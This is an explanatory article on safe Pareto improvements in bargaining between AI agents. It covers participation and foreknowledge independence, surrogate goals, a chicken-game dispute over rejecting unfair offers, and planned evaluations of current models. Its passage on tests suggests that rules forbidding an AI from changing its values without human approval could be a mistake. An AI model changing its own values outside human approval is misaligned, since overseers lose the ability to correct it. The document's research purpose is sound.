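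Suppose an agent can demand half of a pie, which its counterpart will certainly accept, or 0.8 of it, which the counterpart will accept with probability 70%. If the counterpart refuses, the resulting conflict gives each side −1. Demanding 0.8 gives the agent 0.56 − 0.30 = 0.26 on average, so it demands half. If an SPI replaces the conflict with an outcome worth 0 to each side, demanding 0.8 gives the agent 0.56 on average, so it demands 0.8 instead. The counterpart's average payoff then falls from 0.5 to 0.14.

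The Center expects agents to take part in an SPI only if doing so doesn't encourage their counterparts to demand more. It proposes two versions of this condition, both of which are working definitions that it may revise:

- **Participation independence:** an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if its counterpart had not taken part in the SPI.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known, before setting them, that its counterpart would not take part.

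Both definitions also require the SPI itself to preserve the demands in the original program.

In the Center's example, an agent demands 60% whether or not its counterpart takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the counterpart wouldn't take part. The agent's policy satisfies participation independence but violates foreknowledge independence.

The same can happen in the numerical example. Suppose the agent has to set its demand before it learns whether its counterpart will take part in the SPI, and it thinks there is a 90% chance that the counterpart will. Demanding 0.8 then gives the agent 0.53 on average, so it demands 0.8 from everyone. This satisfies participation independence, because a counterpart that stays out faces the same demand as one that takes part. But if the counterpart stays out, there is a 30% chance of a real conflict, which the agent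 would have avoided by demanding half if it had known.

Participation independence gives a counterpart a reason to take part, since staying out wouldn't reduce the demand it faces. This condition holds automatically in the setting of DiGiovanni and colleagues, because players choose their programs independently and renegotiation programs keep their default demands.

The Center is less certain why foreknowledge independence should be necessary, although some researchers consider it important. One benefit is that it protects agents that don't use SPIs. In the numerical example, these agents risk conflict only because the first agent expected its counterpart to use an SPI. This seems a good reason to want the condition, even if agents that use SPIs would take part without it.

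Foreknowledge independence could also affect when an AI should adopt a surrogate goal, such as protecting a worthless statue. If the AI adopts the goal before deciding what to demand, it has a reason to avoid provoking threats against the statue. If it sets its demands first, knowing that later threats will target a statue it doesn't yet care about, it has less reason to moderate them.

Both conditions are hard to verify because they concern what an agent would have done in a different situation. Surrogate goals might make verification easier. If an AI adopts such a goal and delegates all its bargaining to the modified version of itself, counterparts may only need to check that the goal has changed. The Center treats this as an open question.

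Neither condition constrains an agent that doesn't use the SPI. Such an agent might take a counterpart's willingness to use SPIs as a rough sign of flexibility and so demand more. A counterpart that foresees this risk has a reason not to use the SPI either.

### A dispute over rejecting unfair offers

One commenter on the agenda expected capable agents to solve the bargaining problem without SPIs. On this view, they would follow logical decision theory, under which an agent chooses as if its decision also determined what accurate predictors of that decision will expect. Such an agent would reject unfair offers just often enough to make them unprofitable.

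Supporters of this policy illustrate it with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. If neither swerves, each gets −100. A fair coin toss over who swerves gives each driver 2 on average. The agent swerves 97% of the time against an opponent that has committed to driving straight. The opponent then averages 1.85, so it would have done better to accept the coin toss.

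DiGiovanni replied that this makes the threat irrational only for an opponent that knows the agent's policy. An opponent may have committed earlier, while expecting a different policy.

In the chicken example, a little uncertainty about the agent's policy is enough to make the opponent reject the coin toss. Suppose the opponent thinks that the agent either follows the 97% policy or always swerves. Driving straight earns the opponent 1.85 in the first case and 5 in the second, so it beats the coin toss if the opponent thinks there is more than about a 4.8% chance that the agent always swerves. If the opponent drives straight and the agent is following the 97% policy, the agent averages about −4, mostly because of the 3% chance of a crash.

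The agent can deter less certain opponents by swerving slightly less often. For example, swerving 96% of the time would deter an opponent that thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent always swerves, provided the opponent knows that the only other possibility is 96%. But no adjustment can deter an opponent that has already committed because of a mistaken belief.

The commenter therefore assumes that opponents predict the policy correctly or wait until they can verify it. DiGiovanni assumes that opponents may be uncertain and may commit anyway, as Bob does when he avoids the server. The commenter's assumption would be reasonable if all capable agents reasoned their way to the same policy. DiGiovanni objects that agents can share a decision theory but still model the problem differently or focus on different evidence. Agents' past behaviour may not be a reliable guide either, because earlier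 interactions may have involved much lower stakes.

A participant in an earlier discussion of the policy pointed out that the argument is symmetrical, since a target may ignore threats so that others have no reason to make them, and a threatener may ignore the target's policy so that targets have a reason to give in. DiGiovanni has the stronger case, because making threats unprofitable for well-informed opponents doesn't ensure that opponents will be well informed. Still, against an opponent that won't swerve, the policy is much better than never giving in, which would guarantee a crash.

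If this policy were combined with an SPI that replaced a crash with a milder outcome worth −1 to each driver, an opponent that drove straight would average about 4.8, and the 97% policy would no longer deter it. The agent could restore the deterrent by swerving slightly less than half the time against opponents that take part in the SPI. But it would then be bargaining harder because they took part, which violates participation independence.

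### Tests of current AI models

The Center expects that advanced AIs will probably use SPIs without outside help. It worries that earlier AIs, or the people overseeing them, will rule out SPIs by mistake. For example, developers might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then wiped out humanity, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal.

The Center therefore plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that could rule out SPIs, fail to suggest SPIs when they would clearly help, or misunderstand them even after an explanation. It intends to start with simple conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents in more realistic settings. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes an initial workflow and discusses which behaviour counts as unambiguously bad.

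The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* mentions a brief report on early tests of models' willingness to make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs, but gives no results. It says very limited capacity is a bottleneck for the work.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda reports anecdotally that current models were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with substantial context, though useful for some tasks. Its researchers were judging the models as research assistants, so this is little evidence of how often models would make harmful commitments in a negotiation. Models released since April may do better. The Center thinks that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and it is unsure how much it can learn about later models by testing current ones.
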